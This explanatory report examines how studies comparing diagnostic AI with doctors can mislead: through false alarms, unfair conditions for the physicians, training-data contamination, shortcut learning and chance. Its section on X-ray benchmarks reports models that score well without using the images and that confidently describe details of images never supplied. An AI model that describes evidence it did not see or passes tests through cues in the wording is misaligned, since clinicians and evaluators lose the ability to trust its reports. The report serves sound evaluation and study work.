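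Researchers who put sensitivity first can also use these calculations to defend their choice. According to Mayo Clinic, doctors diagnose more than 85% of pancreatic cancers after the disease has spread, and fewer than 15% of patients survive for five years. If an alarm leads only to another scan and weeks of worry, a doctor could reasonably accept many false alarms for each cancer caught in time, so higher sensitivity would matter more than lower specificity.

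The defence still depends on knowing the specificity. In the Mayo test set, REDMOD raised about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found compared with the radiologists. If only 1% of patients went on to develop cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would raise about 32 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Many doctors might accept that, but the number can't be calculated from the sensitivities alone. Researchers who think missed cancers matter more than false alarms can explain why and still publish both sensitivity and specificity, as the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening did.

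The harm from a false alarm also depends on what doctors can do next. Hall (2026) explains in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* that REDMOD assesses the whole pancreas and does not point to a particular spot, because at this stage there is no distinct tumour to find. Doctors may therefore have nothing to biopsy or remove after an alarm, and a healthy patient could face years of repeated scans before anyone can say it was false.

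## Were the experts tested under fair conditions?

Researchers who compare an AI system with doctors decide whether the doctors may open a textbook, how long they can spend on a case and whether they can ask a colleague. If these conditions are worse than the doctors' usual ones, their scores will be too low, even if the researchers chose the cases and reported the results carefully. Microsoft's studies of its diagnostic tool show how much this can matter. On puzzle cases from the same medical journal, generalist doctors averaged 20% in the version published in 2025 and 36% in the version published in 2026.

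### The 2025 test

For their preprint, Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system being tested began with two or three sentences, such as a note that a 52-year-old man in Argentina had a fever and was struggling to get enough oxygen. The doctor or AI could then ask questions, order tests or give a single final diagnosis, which ended the case.

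A language model called the Gatekeeper stood in for the patient's record. It had the whole case file but was instructed to reveal only what a doctor could learn from a specific question or test. For example, a request for "blood work" was too vague, while a request for a complete blood count would get a result. In early trials, the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the original article didn't mention a test, which hinted to those being tested that they were on the wrong track. The researchers then had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

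Another language model, the Judge, compared each final diagnosis with the published one and graded it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning roughly that the patient would have received the same treatment. Microsoft's physicians also graded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from doctors. They disagreed with the Judge about only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The Judge ran on o3, the same OpenAI model that powered the AI system in the main results, so the two could make some of the same errors. But with so few disagreements, grading errors can't explain much of the 60-point gap.

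The AI system, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. After a debate, the panel agrees on a question to ask, a test to order or a diagnosis to give.

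The test included 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had not looked at while building MAI-DxO. The physicians completed an average of 36 cases each and spent 11.8 minutes per case.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
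|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with simple instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI results in the table cover all 304 cases, while the physicians' results cover only 56. This difference doesn't explain the gap in accuracy, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. The physicians' restraint in ordering tests doesn't explain it either, since the low-cost version of MAI-DxO spent less than they did. The best physician diagnosed 41% of cases correctly, about half the AI system's rate.

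The most disputed condition was that Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. The original cases are available online, so a doctor with a search engine might have found the article and copied the answer. Some search engines also display AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability.

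These are sensible reasons, and MAI-DxO couldn't look anything up either. But a language model is trained on a large amount of medical writing and can draw on it without searching. Doctors learn to look up what they don't remember, so the ban limited them more. The researchers could have given the doctors a closed library of textbooks and guidelines that didn't include the journal's cases.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that doctors are normally free to consult textbooks, colleagues and AI, and they call their human results a first approximation. Fortune (2025) reported that the tool had diagnosed cases four times as accurately as physicians, omitting the abstract's qualification that these were generalist physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* was more sceptical and listed the help the doctors had gone without.

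### What happened when doctors could look things up

Reuters reported that in the version *Science* published on 22 October 2026, the generalists could use textbooks and the internet. They scored 36.1% on the journal cases, compared with 83.2% for MAI-DxO, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The Korean article *Microsoft Unveils Medical Diagnosis Tool MAI-DxO* (Park, 2026) reports that Microsoft also gave a figure of 22% for doctors without references.

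The doctors' headline score rose by about 16 percentage points between the two versions, from 19.9% to 36.1%. In the new version, doctors with references scored about 14 points higher than doctors without them, so references could account for most of the rise. Confirming this would require testing the same doctors, or doctors assigned at random, with and without references on comparable cases. If Microsoft recruited a separate group for the open-book test, its members may have been more skilled or more motivated. Any doctor who found the original article online would also have raised the open-book score without showing diagnostic skill.

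An earlier experiment suggests that references have an effect of about this size. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested 20 clinicians on 302 cases from the same journal. Two clinicians read each case and listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help. The researchers then randomly assigned one to use search engines and standard medical references, and the other to use those plus AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The right disease appeared in 33.6% of the unaided lists and 44.4% of the lists made with search and references alone, a gain of about 11 points.

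In Microsoft's new version, allowing doctors to use references cut MAI-DxO's lead over them from 61 points to 47. The earlier ban on references had therefore inflated the tool's lead, but it accounted for a little less than a quarter of it. Critics who attributed the 2025 result mainly to the lack of textbooks were wrong about these cases, at least for generalists.

The *Science* version also added cases drawn from 325 emergency admissions, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and generalists 46.8%. The cases are text adapted from MIMIC, the collection of Boston hospital records also used for the cases in the MIRA study. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe them on the benchmark's web page, *SDBench*, as closer in form to discharge summaries than to the journal's case reports.

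The board-certified physicians in that study scored 78%, but on a narrower and probably easier set of cases. Neither that score nor the generalists' 47% shows how well doctors in general diagnose emergency patients, and the size of AI's claimed advantage over doctors depends on which score is used for comparison.

### Conditions to match

The Microsoft preprint describes its methods in unusual detail, which makes it useful for working out what to check in other studies.

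| Condition | What to ask | Microsoft's 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Did the experts get the facts they would have at work? | Both sides typed requests to the same simulated record |
| Tools | Could the experts use their usual references and software? | No search engines, online references or AI |
| Time | Did they have as long as such a case would normally get? | No limit, but an average of 11.8 minutes |
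| Specialty | Do they normally handle such cases? | All 21 were generalists |
| Practice | Could each side practise and learn from its mistakes? | Developers had 248 earlier cases to work with; doctors never learned whether they were right |
| Incentives | Did the experts have good reason to try hard? | The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible |
| Teamwork | Could they consult colleagues? | Doctors worked alone |

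A test can be unfair even when both sides work under the same conditions. *AgentClinic*, a benchmark of simulated patients, gave three physicians the same instructions and constraints as the language models, including a limit of 20 exchanges before a diagnosis. The physicians averaged 54%, compared with 62.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, and 51.6% for GPT-4. People normally use language models by typing, but a doctor usually sees the patient, hears how she describes the pain and feels where it hurts. The design can compare how well people and models reason from text. A claim about diagnosing real patients needs a test in which doctors can examine them and the AI system receives whatever it would have in a clinic.

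Time and incentives are harder to judge. Microsoft's physicians could take as long as they liked, but a doctor who wants to finish many cases has a reason to move on when she gets stuck. In a hospital, she might read about the patient's symptoms overnight and return with a new idea. The physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate. Some of the others might have done better with more patience, but it may also be that better doctors order more tests. Researchers could give each doctor fewer cases and pay a bonus for correct answers. That wouldn't recreate the pressure of treating someone who might die, but it would reward accuracy over speed.

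Special preparation can explain little of the gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors. The developers could adjust MAI-DxO using 248 cases from the same journal, and the doctors had no comparable preparation. But the system did about as well on the 56 hidden cases as on the others, and the plain o3 model scored 78.6% with only brief instructions. MAI-DxO's simulated team of five roles also wasn't the main reason it beat the doctors, who worked alone. The team raised o3's accuracy by only about 3 points, although it cut the cost of tests by 40%.

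Specialty deserves more attention than years of experience. In the MIRA study, Ferber and colleagues report that the two board-certified members of the mixed group were a radiologist with 12 years' experience and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer with 15. The group also had four residents, one of whom had passed the German licensing exam but had not yet practised. The physicians in the other group did better, although their 7 to 11 years of experience were fewer than either specialist had. Radiologists spend most of their careers interpreting images, so 12 years in the specialty gives them limited practice in questioning a patient with stomach pain.

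Most of these mismatches lower the human score, but test conditions can also raise it. A family doctor who knows she is looking at puzzle cases will think of rare diseases sooner than she would at her clinic. She also has no patients waiting and no interruptions.

### Which humans should an AI system have to beat?

Nori and colleagues defend their choice of generalists partly on the grounds that the journal's cases cover too many diseases for any doctor to master. Frontier AI models, they argue, combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. They think the results could matter most for clinicians in remote or poorly funded settings. A doctor who works alone, far from any specialist, is a reasonable comparator for a tool meant to help her. But her clinic may lack the scanners and laboratories that MAI-DxO relies on, so the comparison should limit both sides to the tests available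 there.

According to Park, the technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases in a large hospital. Microsoft's test also gave no credit for a good referral, but a primary care doctor who can't name a rare cancer has still done her job if she recognizes that something is seriously wrong and refers the patient to a cancer specialist.

An AI system's lead can disappear when the human experts are better matched to the cases. In an ophthalmology comparison, AMIE scored 83.0% and the human experts 83.7%. This result shows why the size of a lead is a poor measure of an AI system's skill, since matching specialists in their own field may be a greater achievement than beating generalists by 47 points on cases they would normally refer. It doesn't show that specialists would have matched MAI-DxO, because the systems and cases differed from Microsoft's.

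Comparing an AI system with individual specialists can also be unfair to humans if the cases come from many fields. Suppose a hospital has specialists in ten fields, and a test contains ten cases from each field. Each specialist solves 70% of the cases in her own field and 20% of the other cases.

| How the humans work | Cases solved, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Each specialist attempts all 100 cases alone | 25 |
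| Every case goes to the right specialist | 70 |
| One case in five goes to the wrong specialist | 60 |

An AI system that solved 60 cases would outscore every specialist in the hospital by 35 points. The specialists together would still solve more cases than the AI if every referral were correct, and the same number if a fifth were wrong. A fair test of a team therefore has to include referrals, because choosing the right specialist is part of the diagnosis. A test that assigned each case to the right specialist would give the humans a valuable clue.

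Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether researchers should compare frontier AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. They still describe MAI-DxO's performance as "superhuman". The word fits if it means better than any one of the 21 generalists, but the study didn't test whether the system was better than a team. Supporters can reply that most patients never see a full team, and that a team takes longer and costs much more. These are good reasons to use the tool, but they concern cost and access more than diagnostic skill.

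The most demanding comparison for an AI is with doctors who already use AI. In the experiment by McDuff and colleagues, AMIE working alone included the right disease in 59.1% of its lists of possible diagnoses.

| Clinicians' help | Right disease in the list | AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 25.5 points |
| Search and standard references | 44.4% | 14.7 points |
| Search, standard references and AMIE | 51.7% | 7.4 points |

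AMIE's lead changes more than threefold depending on the comparator, even with the same model and the same cases. The first row is of little use to a hospital whose doctors already consult a language model. Such a hospital needs to know whether a new system working alone would do better than its doctors do with their current tools.

There are also good reasons to test doctors without AI. When doctors use AI, their scores partly reflect its knowledge, so they don't show what people can do by themselves. Those scores also go out of date whenever doctors switch to a better model. Researchers can avoid choosing by testing doctors under several conditions, as McDuff and colleagues did.

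Fair test conditions need to include the doctors' ordinary tools. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a study in which 42 orthopaedic physicians judged 40 cases alone and then again with a language model's suggestions. They could not consult references before finishing both rounds. This restriction keeps the researchers from crediting the model with something a doctor found in a book, so the study can show what the model adds to a doctor's memory. It can't show how much the model would add for a doctor who would otherwise have looked the disease up.

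*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) says that whether AI or doctors perform better is the wrong question for the future of healthcare. If doctors and AI systems will work together, their combined performance matters more than which is better alone. But a health service considering letting an AI system diagnose patients without a doctor does need a direct comparison. It should compare the system with the care those patients would otherwise receive, which ranges from a specialist team with every modern tool to a long wait to see anyone.

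## Could the AI system have scored well without doing the task?

In an accuracy study, radiologists should read each scan without knowing the patient's final diagnosis. A radiologist who knows that the patient has cancer will look harder and call fainter shadows tumours, so her measured sensitivity will be too high. QUADAS-2 therefore includes a question about whether the people who interpreted the index test knew the results of the reference standard.

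Researchers can easily hide a diagnosis from a radiologist, but an AI system is harder to blind because it may have learned information about the answers during training. Any route by which such information reaches the system is called leakage.

The most obvious way this could happen is contamination, meaning the training data included the test questions. Language models learn from text collected across the web, where many exam questions appear with their answers. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions and a doctor can answer 74%. If the model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 76% and appear to beat the doctor.

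When researchers divide medical images at random, the same patient can end up in both the training set and the test set. Suppose they put four-fifths of their X-rays into the training set. If a patient has five X-rays and one is in the test set, at least one of the others is almost certainly in the training set. The system could then recognize the patient's ribs or pacemaker and repeat the diagnosis it learned. Researchers can prevent this by dividing up patients instead of images.

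A system can also learn a clue that accompanies the disease in one collection of images but has little to do with the disease. This is called shortcut learning. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from another where 1% do. A program that recognizes only the first hospital's scanner, and flags everything from it, would find 300 of the 310 cases of pneumonia and correctly clear 990 of the 1,690 patients without it. Its AUC would be 0.78, even though it uses no information about the lungs. At either hospital alone, its AUC would be 0.5.

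Some X-ray models have learned clues other than signs of disease. In 2018 Zech and colleagues showed that neural networks could tell which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and that a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of the disease did worse at other hospitals. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues found that models for detecting COVID-19 relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers on the X-ray.

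### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

The wording of a question can also give away the answer. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On a sample of 200 cases, Google's MedGemma model scored 83.8% and the best of three radiology residents scored 77.3%, a gap of about 13 questions. Pal and colleagues called this a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance, although residents are still in training.

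GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the benchmark's questions from radiologists' reports, without using the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could also answer them without the images. They used a version of Qwen2.5, a language model that can't process images. It has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while some of its competitors have hundreds of billions. It came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 of the public questions and answers with the images removed, then tested it on other questions, including a private set.

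The text-only model beat all the frontier models in the comparison that can process images as well as text, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Asadi and colleagues attribute this to hidden cues in the wording and structure of the questions, but they did not identify all of them. Some cues may reflect ordinary medical knowledge, since a model that knows which findings are common can rule out unlikely options. Others may come from patterns in GPT-4o's writing, such as phrasing wrong options differently from right ones.

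The result shows that a system can pass this test without an X-ray. MedGemma may not have passed it that way, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. But MedGemma's 84% is weak evidence that it reads X-rays better than residents do, because nobody knows how much of that score depended on the images.

Asadi and colleagues also tested four frontier models on six other benchmarks, with and without the images or video. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. These percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with the images and 50% by guessing without them has kept 71% of its accuracy.

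A reader can't tell from a model's explanation whether it used the image. When the researchers asked 200 questions about images they had not supplied, the models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. For example, Gemini 3 Pro said that a nonexistent photograph showed exactly ninety-eight people.

In the proposed remedy, B-Clean, researchers first give every competing model the questions without the images. They then delete each question that at least one model answered correctly, and compare the models on the rest with the images restored. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks cleaned this way.

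B-Clean also deletes many good questions. If three models guess independently on questions with five options, at least one will be right about 49% of the time, so cleaning would remove nearly half of even a flawless test. Cleaning also tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong option, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. The scores don't show how well any of those models reads images, and they can't be compared with a doctor's score on the full test.

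### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight systems that anyone can download. Five could process both images and text, two received only the text of the question, and one was a simple image classifier. Most of the test's 2,548 yes-or-no questions asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs.

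One text-only system, a version of MedGemma, scored 55.3%, while two multimodal systems scored 47.9% and 46.6%. Always answering no would have scored 52%. In one group of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so always answering yes would have scored 100%. The text-only MedGemma scored 91.8% on these questions, more than the multimodal systems that used the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested which systems were using the X-rays by asking the same question with another patient's X-ray. They used two substitutes, one that matched the original on the finding in question and one that did not. A perfect reader would keep every answer with the first substitute and change every answer with the second. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that changed.

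| System | Finding unchanged | Finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 0% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Med | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 | 22% | 54% |
| Image-only classifier | 18% | 60% |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. The other four systems used the image, but when the correct answer reversed, they failed to change roughly half of the answers they had originally gotten right.

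Two radiologists and all the systems then judged 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems that used the images wrongly reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the X-rays without it, which was their main weakness compared with the radiologists.

On another set of 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100%. A study with only those 80 cases could have reported that AI beat all three radiologists, even though the model ignores the X-ray. As with Microsoft's puzzle cases, readers would have had no specificity figure to reveal the problem.

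These results come from downloadable models and are weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones. But they show that a system that cannot read an X-ray can score close to or above a radiologist.

### The OpenEvidence dispute

People began arguing publicly about contamination in June 2026, when researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published a comparison of AI tools in *Nature Medicine*. They tested three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer doctors' questions using medical literature. The general models did better on all three tests. The study compared only AI systems, but developers also use such tests to support claims that compare AI with doctors.

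Two of the tests were public. Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6% on 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6% on 500 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations.

OpenEvidence objected that the general models had already learned the questions and answers. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer (2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*) that his company had chosen not to train on them. The company also said that HealthBench rewarded style. It accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had sought access to OpenEvidence's software for an in-house medical AI and the company had refused. Spichak reports in *Generalist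 Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper.

Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests. The paper acknowledges that models may have seen the public questions in training. Its main response to the concern about contamination is the third test, which used 100 never-public questions that clinicians had asked NYU's internal version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians, who did not know which system had written each answer, gave the general models average scores between 3.52 and 3.62 out of 4, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate.

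The study's *Peer Review File* shows that the team added this test after a referee complained about contamination. The referee also objected that an OpenAI model was grading answers to an OpenAI benchmark. The team replaced it with a panel of three models, but these were the same general models that were being compared in the study. The file also shows that the general models had web search switched on, so they might have found some of the public questions and answers during the test even if they had not memorized them.

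Contamination can't explain the result on the private questions, so they are the study's best evidence. But doctors may ask a general chatbot and a medical reference tool different questions. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions tended to be short, while those in a later study favouring OpenEvidence were far longer.

That study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. Physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them. For accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence's answer about 25 percentage points more often than a general model's. The researchers were independent of OpenEvidence, but the company approached them three days after the NYU paper appeared, supplied the questions, ran the surveys and paid the physicians.

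The general models and OpenEvidence thus each won on questions that doctors had asked that type of system. Physicians in Feng and colleagues' study also preferred OpenEvidence on 187 HealthBench questions, by 14 points for accuracy. This suggests that the grading method contributed to OpenEvidence's poor HealthBench score in the NYU study, although the two studies tested different versions of GPT and Claude.

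The specialized tools also did better in later tests. Palmer reports on NOHARM, a benchmark built from real requests for specialist advice. Its makers published only a sample of the cases. Four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), OpenEvidence ranked seventh of ten systems on standardized cases but first on real-world ones.

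OpenEvidence has still used public tests when it does well on them. In September 2026, Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, one of the two tests the company had called contaminated. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski notes that the company had also advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam in 2025, and asks whether it would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if its tool had done badly. The company's objection to public questions is still sound, but it applies equally to its own scores.

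### What each check can't rule out

Removing the image or other input shows how high a system can score from the question alone, but not whether the system uses the image when it has one. The result also depends on the system's default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the multimodal systems that normally used the image changed how they responded, and every answer they gave to a question about a finding was no. Their accuracy then depended only on how many of the correct answers were no.

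GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Researchers who ask for a guess may therefore underestimate how much the wording of the questions reveals about the answers. Giving doctors the questions without the images would also help. If they did well too, ordinary medical knowledge would explain part of the AI system's score.

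Swapping the image is a stronger test of whether a system uses it, but a system can pass by using the wrong part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues matched X-rays on one finding, so the substitutes could differ in other ways. A program that detects a collapsed lung by the drain doctors insert to treat it would change its answer when it should, yet miss every untreated patient. Covering the diseased area can help detect this kind of error, but signs of the disease may still be visible outside the covered area. When the researchers covered the diseased area, one radiologist changed 38% of his correct answers and another changed only 13% of hers.

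Researchers can rule out that a model was trained on the test cases by using cases dated after its training, if the developer discloses that date and has not updated the model since. For a similar reason, Microsoft used its most recent journal cases as a hidden test set. New cases may still allow shortcuts, because the X-rays may come from the same scanners and the questions from the same writers. A system with web search may also find the published answer during the test.

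A private test set protects against memorized answers for longer than a public one, but the text-only model in the *Mirage* study did well on private questions because they had the same patterns as the public ones. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The NYU team published only a sample of its 100 clinical questions, and UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the test. Researchers who test a commercial model usually have to send their questions to the company's computers, so the questions may not stay private after their first use. An independent body could hold the questions, let outside experts inspect them confidentially, and replace them regularly.

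## Is the difference larger than chance and selection would produce?

Even on a fair test, an AI system can beat doctors by chance, because a different sample of patients or doctors might have given a different result. Researchers can also run many comparisons and report the most favourable one, which can make a chance difference look real.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of physicians in six experiments. Some of the models' leads were very large, while others were differences of only a few patients. Fortune (2026) quoted Arjun Manrai, a senior author, saying the AI had "eclipsed both prior models and our physician baselines".

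### Five experiments on written cases

Five of the experiments tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on written cases. The doctors' scores came from earlier studies.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose published puzzle cases | 143 | Right disease in 78% of its lists | Did worse on the 101 cases they shared |
| Write up the reasoning | 20, in four stages each | 78 of 80 perfect scores | 28 of 80 for senior doctors, 16 of 72 for doctors in training |
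| Decide how to manage patients | 5 | 89% of the points | 34% with ordinary references, 41% with GPT-4 |
| Diagnose unpublished cases | 6 | 97% of the points | 74% with ordinary references, 76% with GPT-4 |
| Estimate the chance of disease | 5 | Smaller average error on 11 of 12 estimates | Smaller average error on 1 of 12 |

The figures in the last row come from a preprint of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The 553 clinicians did better than the model on only one estimate, the chance of a urinary tract infection after a positive test. The correct figure was at most 8%, but the clinicians' median estimate was 80% and the model's was 90%.

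The largest lead, on managing patients, has drawn the most criticism. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* reproduces a letter to *Science* objecting that the scoring rewarded long answers. One question offered 19 points across 22 items and took nothing off for unnecessary tests. Length probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because GPT-4 can also write long lists and scored only 42%. But the graders scored only the new model's answers, and other people had graded the doctors in an earlier study, so differences between graders could account for some of the gap. No statistical test can detect a fault of this kind, and the tests described below address only chance.

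### The emergency patients

The sixth experiment avoided these faults by testing o1 and two doctors on the same real patients. According to the preprint, the researchers randomly selected 80 people who came to a Boston emergency department over two weeks and were ill enough to be admitted. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

The model and the doctors read text from each patient's records at three points, without seeing or questioning the patient. At triage, they had little more than a nurse's note and the patient's vital signs. Later they also saw test results and notes by the treating doctors. Each time, they listed up to five possible diagnoses.

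Two other physicians, both members of the research team, had read each patient's full record, including later visits, to settle the correct diagnosis. They then graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A grade of 4 or 5 meant that the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one. Another language model had put all the lists into the same format. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The two gave the same grade to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion.

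| Lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis, of 76 | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Many headlines said that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, pointed out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that both doctors were internal medicine specialists. She added that emergency doctors deliberately list conditions that could kill the patient ahead of more likely ones, so they would score worse on this measure. The broadcaster NPR corrected its headline.

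Other experts were more positive. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation "exemplary". Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield called the gap at triage genuine, but regretted that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. The model got only 25 patients wrong at triage, so that analysis could have revealed little. In Narang's (2026) *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, another senior author, said the basic claim was that the models' diagnostic performance holds up with real clinical data. He did not think the technology could replace doctors.

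### Is 51 out of 76 really better than 42?

A 95% confidence interval shows how far a score might be from the true score because of chance in which patients were sampled. If researchers repeated a study many times with new patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. At triage, the interval runs from about 56% to 77% for o1 and from about 44% to 66% for doctor 1.

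The overlap between these wide intervals doesn't mean the difference is due to chance, because each interval is calculated as if its score came from a separate group of patients. The study had a paired design, so both diagnosed the same patients, and only the patients whom one got right and the other got wrong help show which is better.

McNemar's test uses only the patients on whom the model and the doctor disagreed. If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the model would be right about half the time. The test gives a P value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two were equally accurate. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05.

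The model's lead over doctor 1 was nine patients, but many different splits could produce it.

| Only o1 right | Only doctor 1 right | Both right | Neither right | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 42 | 25 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 1 | 41 | 24 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 6 | 36 | 19 | 0.08 |
| 34 | 25 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |

In every row, the model scores 67.1% and the doctor 55.3%. Readers can't tell from the two percentages alone whether the lead is significant, so researchers who use a paired design should publish all four counts.

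The main text of the *Science* article doesn't give them for the doctors. Brodeur and colleagues instead used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which can allow for some patients being harder to diagnose than others, and found significant differences at the first two stages. The preprint had called the model's performance "superhuman" without reporting a significance test for these patients.

The article uses McNemar's test to compare o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 puzzle cases. It reports that o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 62 cases and GPT-4 in 51 (P = 0.015). These figures are consistent with o1-preview alone solving 14 cases and GPT-4 alone solving 3.

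Many researchers don't report how uncertain their results are. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference, most of which claimed that a new AI method beat older ones. Among papers on classifying images, the median lead in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical lead was about five images. Only 13% of these papers tested for statistical significance. The researchers estimated that 86% of them had more than a 5% chance that the winning method was no better than the runner-up, and 58% had more than a 30% chance. They had to estimate how often the methods were right on the same images, because the papers rarely reported it. A five-image lead over a radiologist would be no more convincing than these leads of one AI method over another.

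### Two doctors are a very small sample

A claim that AI outperforms doctors is about doctors in general, so the doctors in a study are a sample, just as the patients are. Testing two doctors on a million patients would measure those two almost perfectly but reveal little about other doctors.

Suppose that doctors' true scores vary around the profession's average with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the AI system's lead varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 50 points, which is plausible when each answer is simply right or wrong. A simplified formula for the margin of error is:

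margin of error ≈ 2 × √(10² ÷ number of doctors + 50² ÷ number of cases)

| Doctors | Cases | Margin of error for the AI system's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 18 points either way |
| 2 | 7,600 | 14 points either way |
| 20 | 76 | 12 points either way |
| 20 | 760 | 6 points either way |

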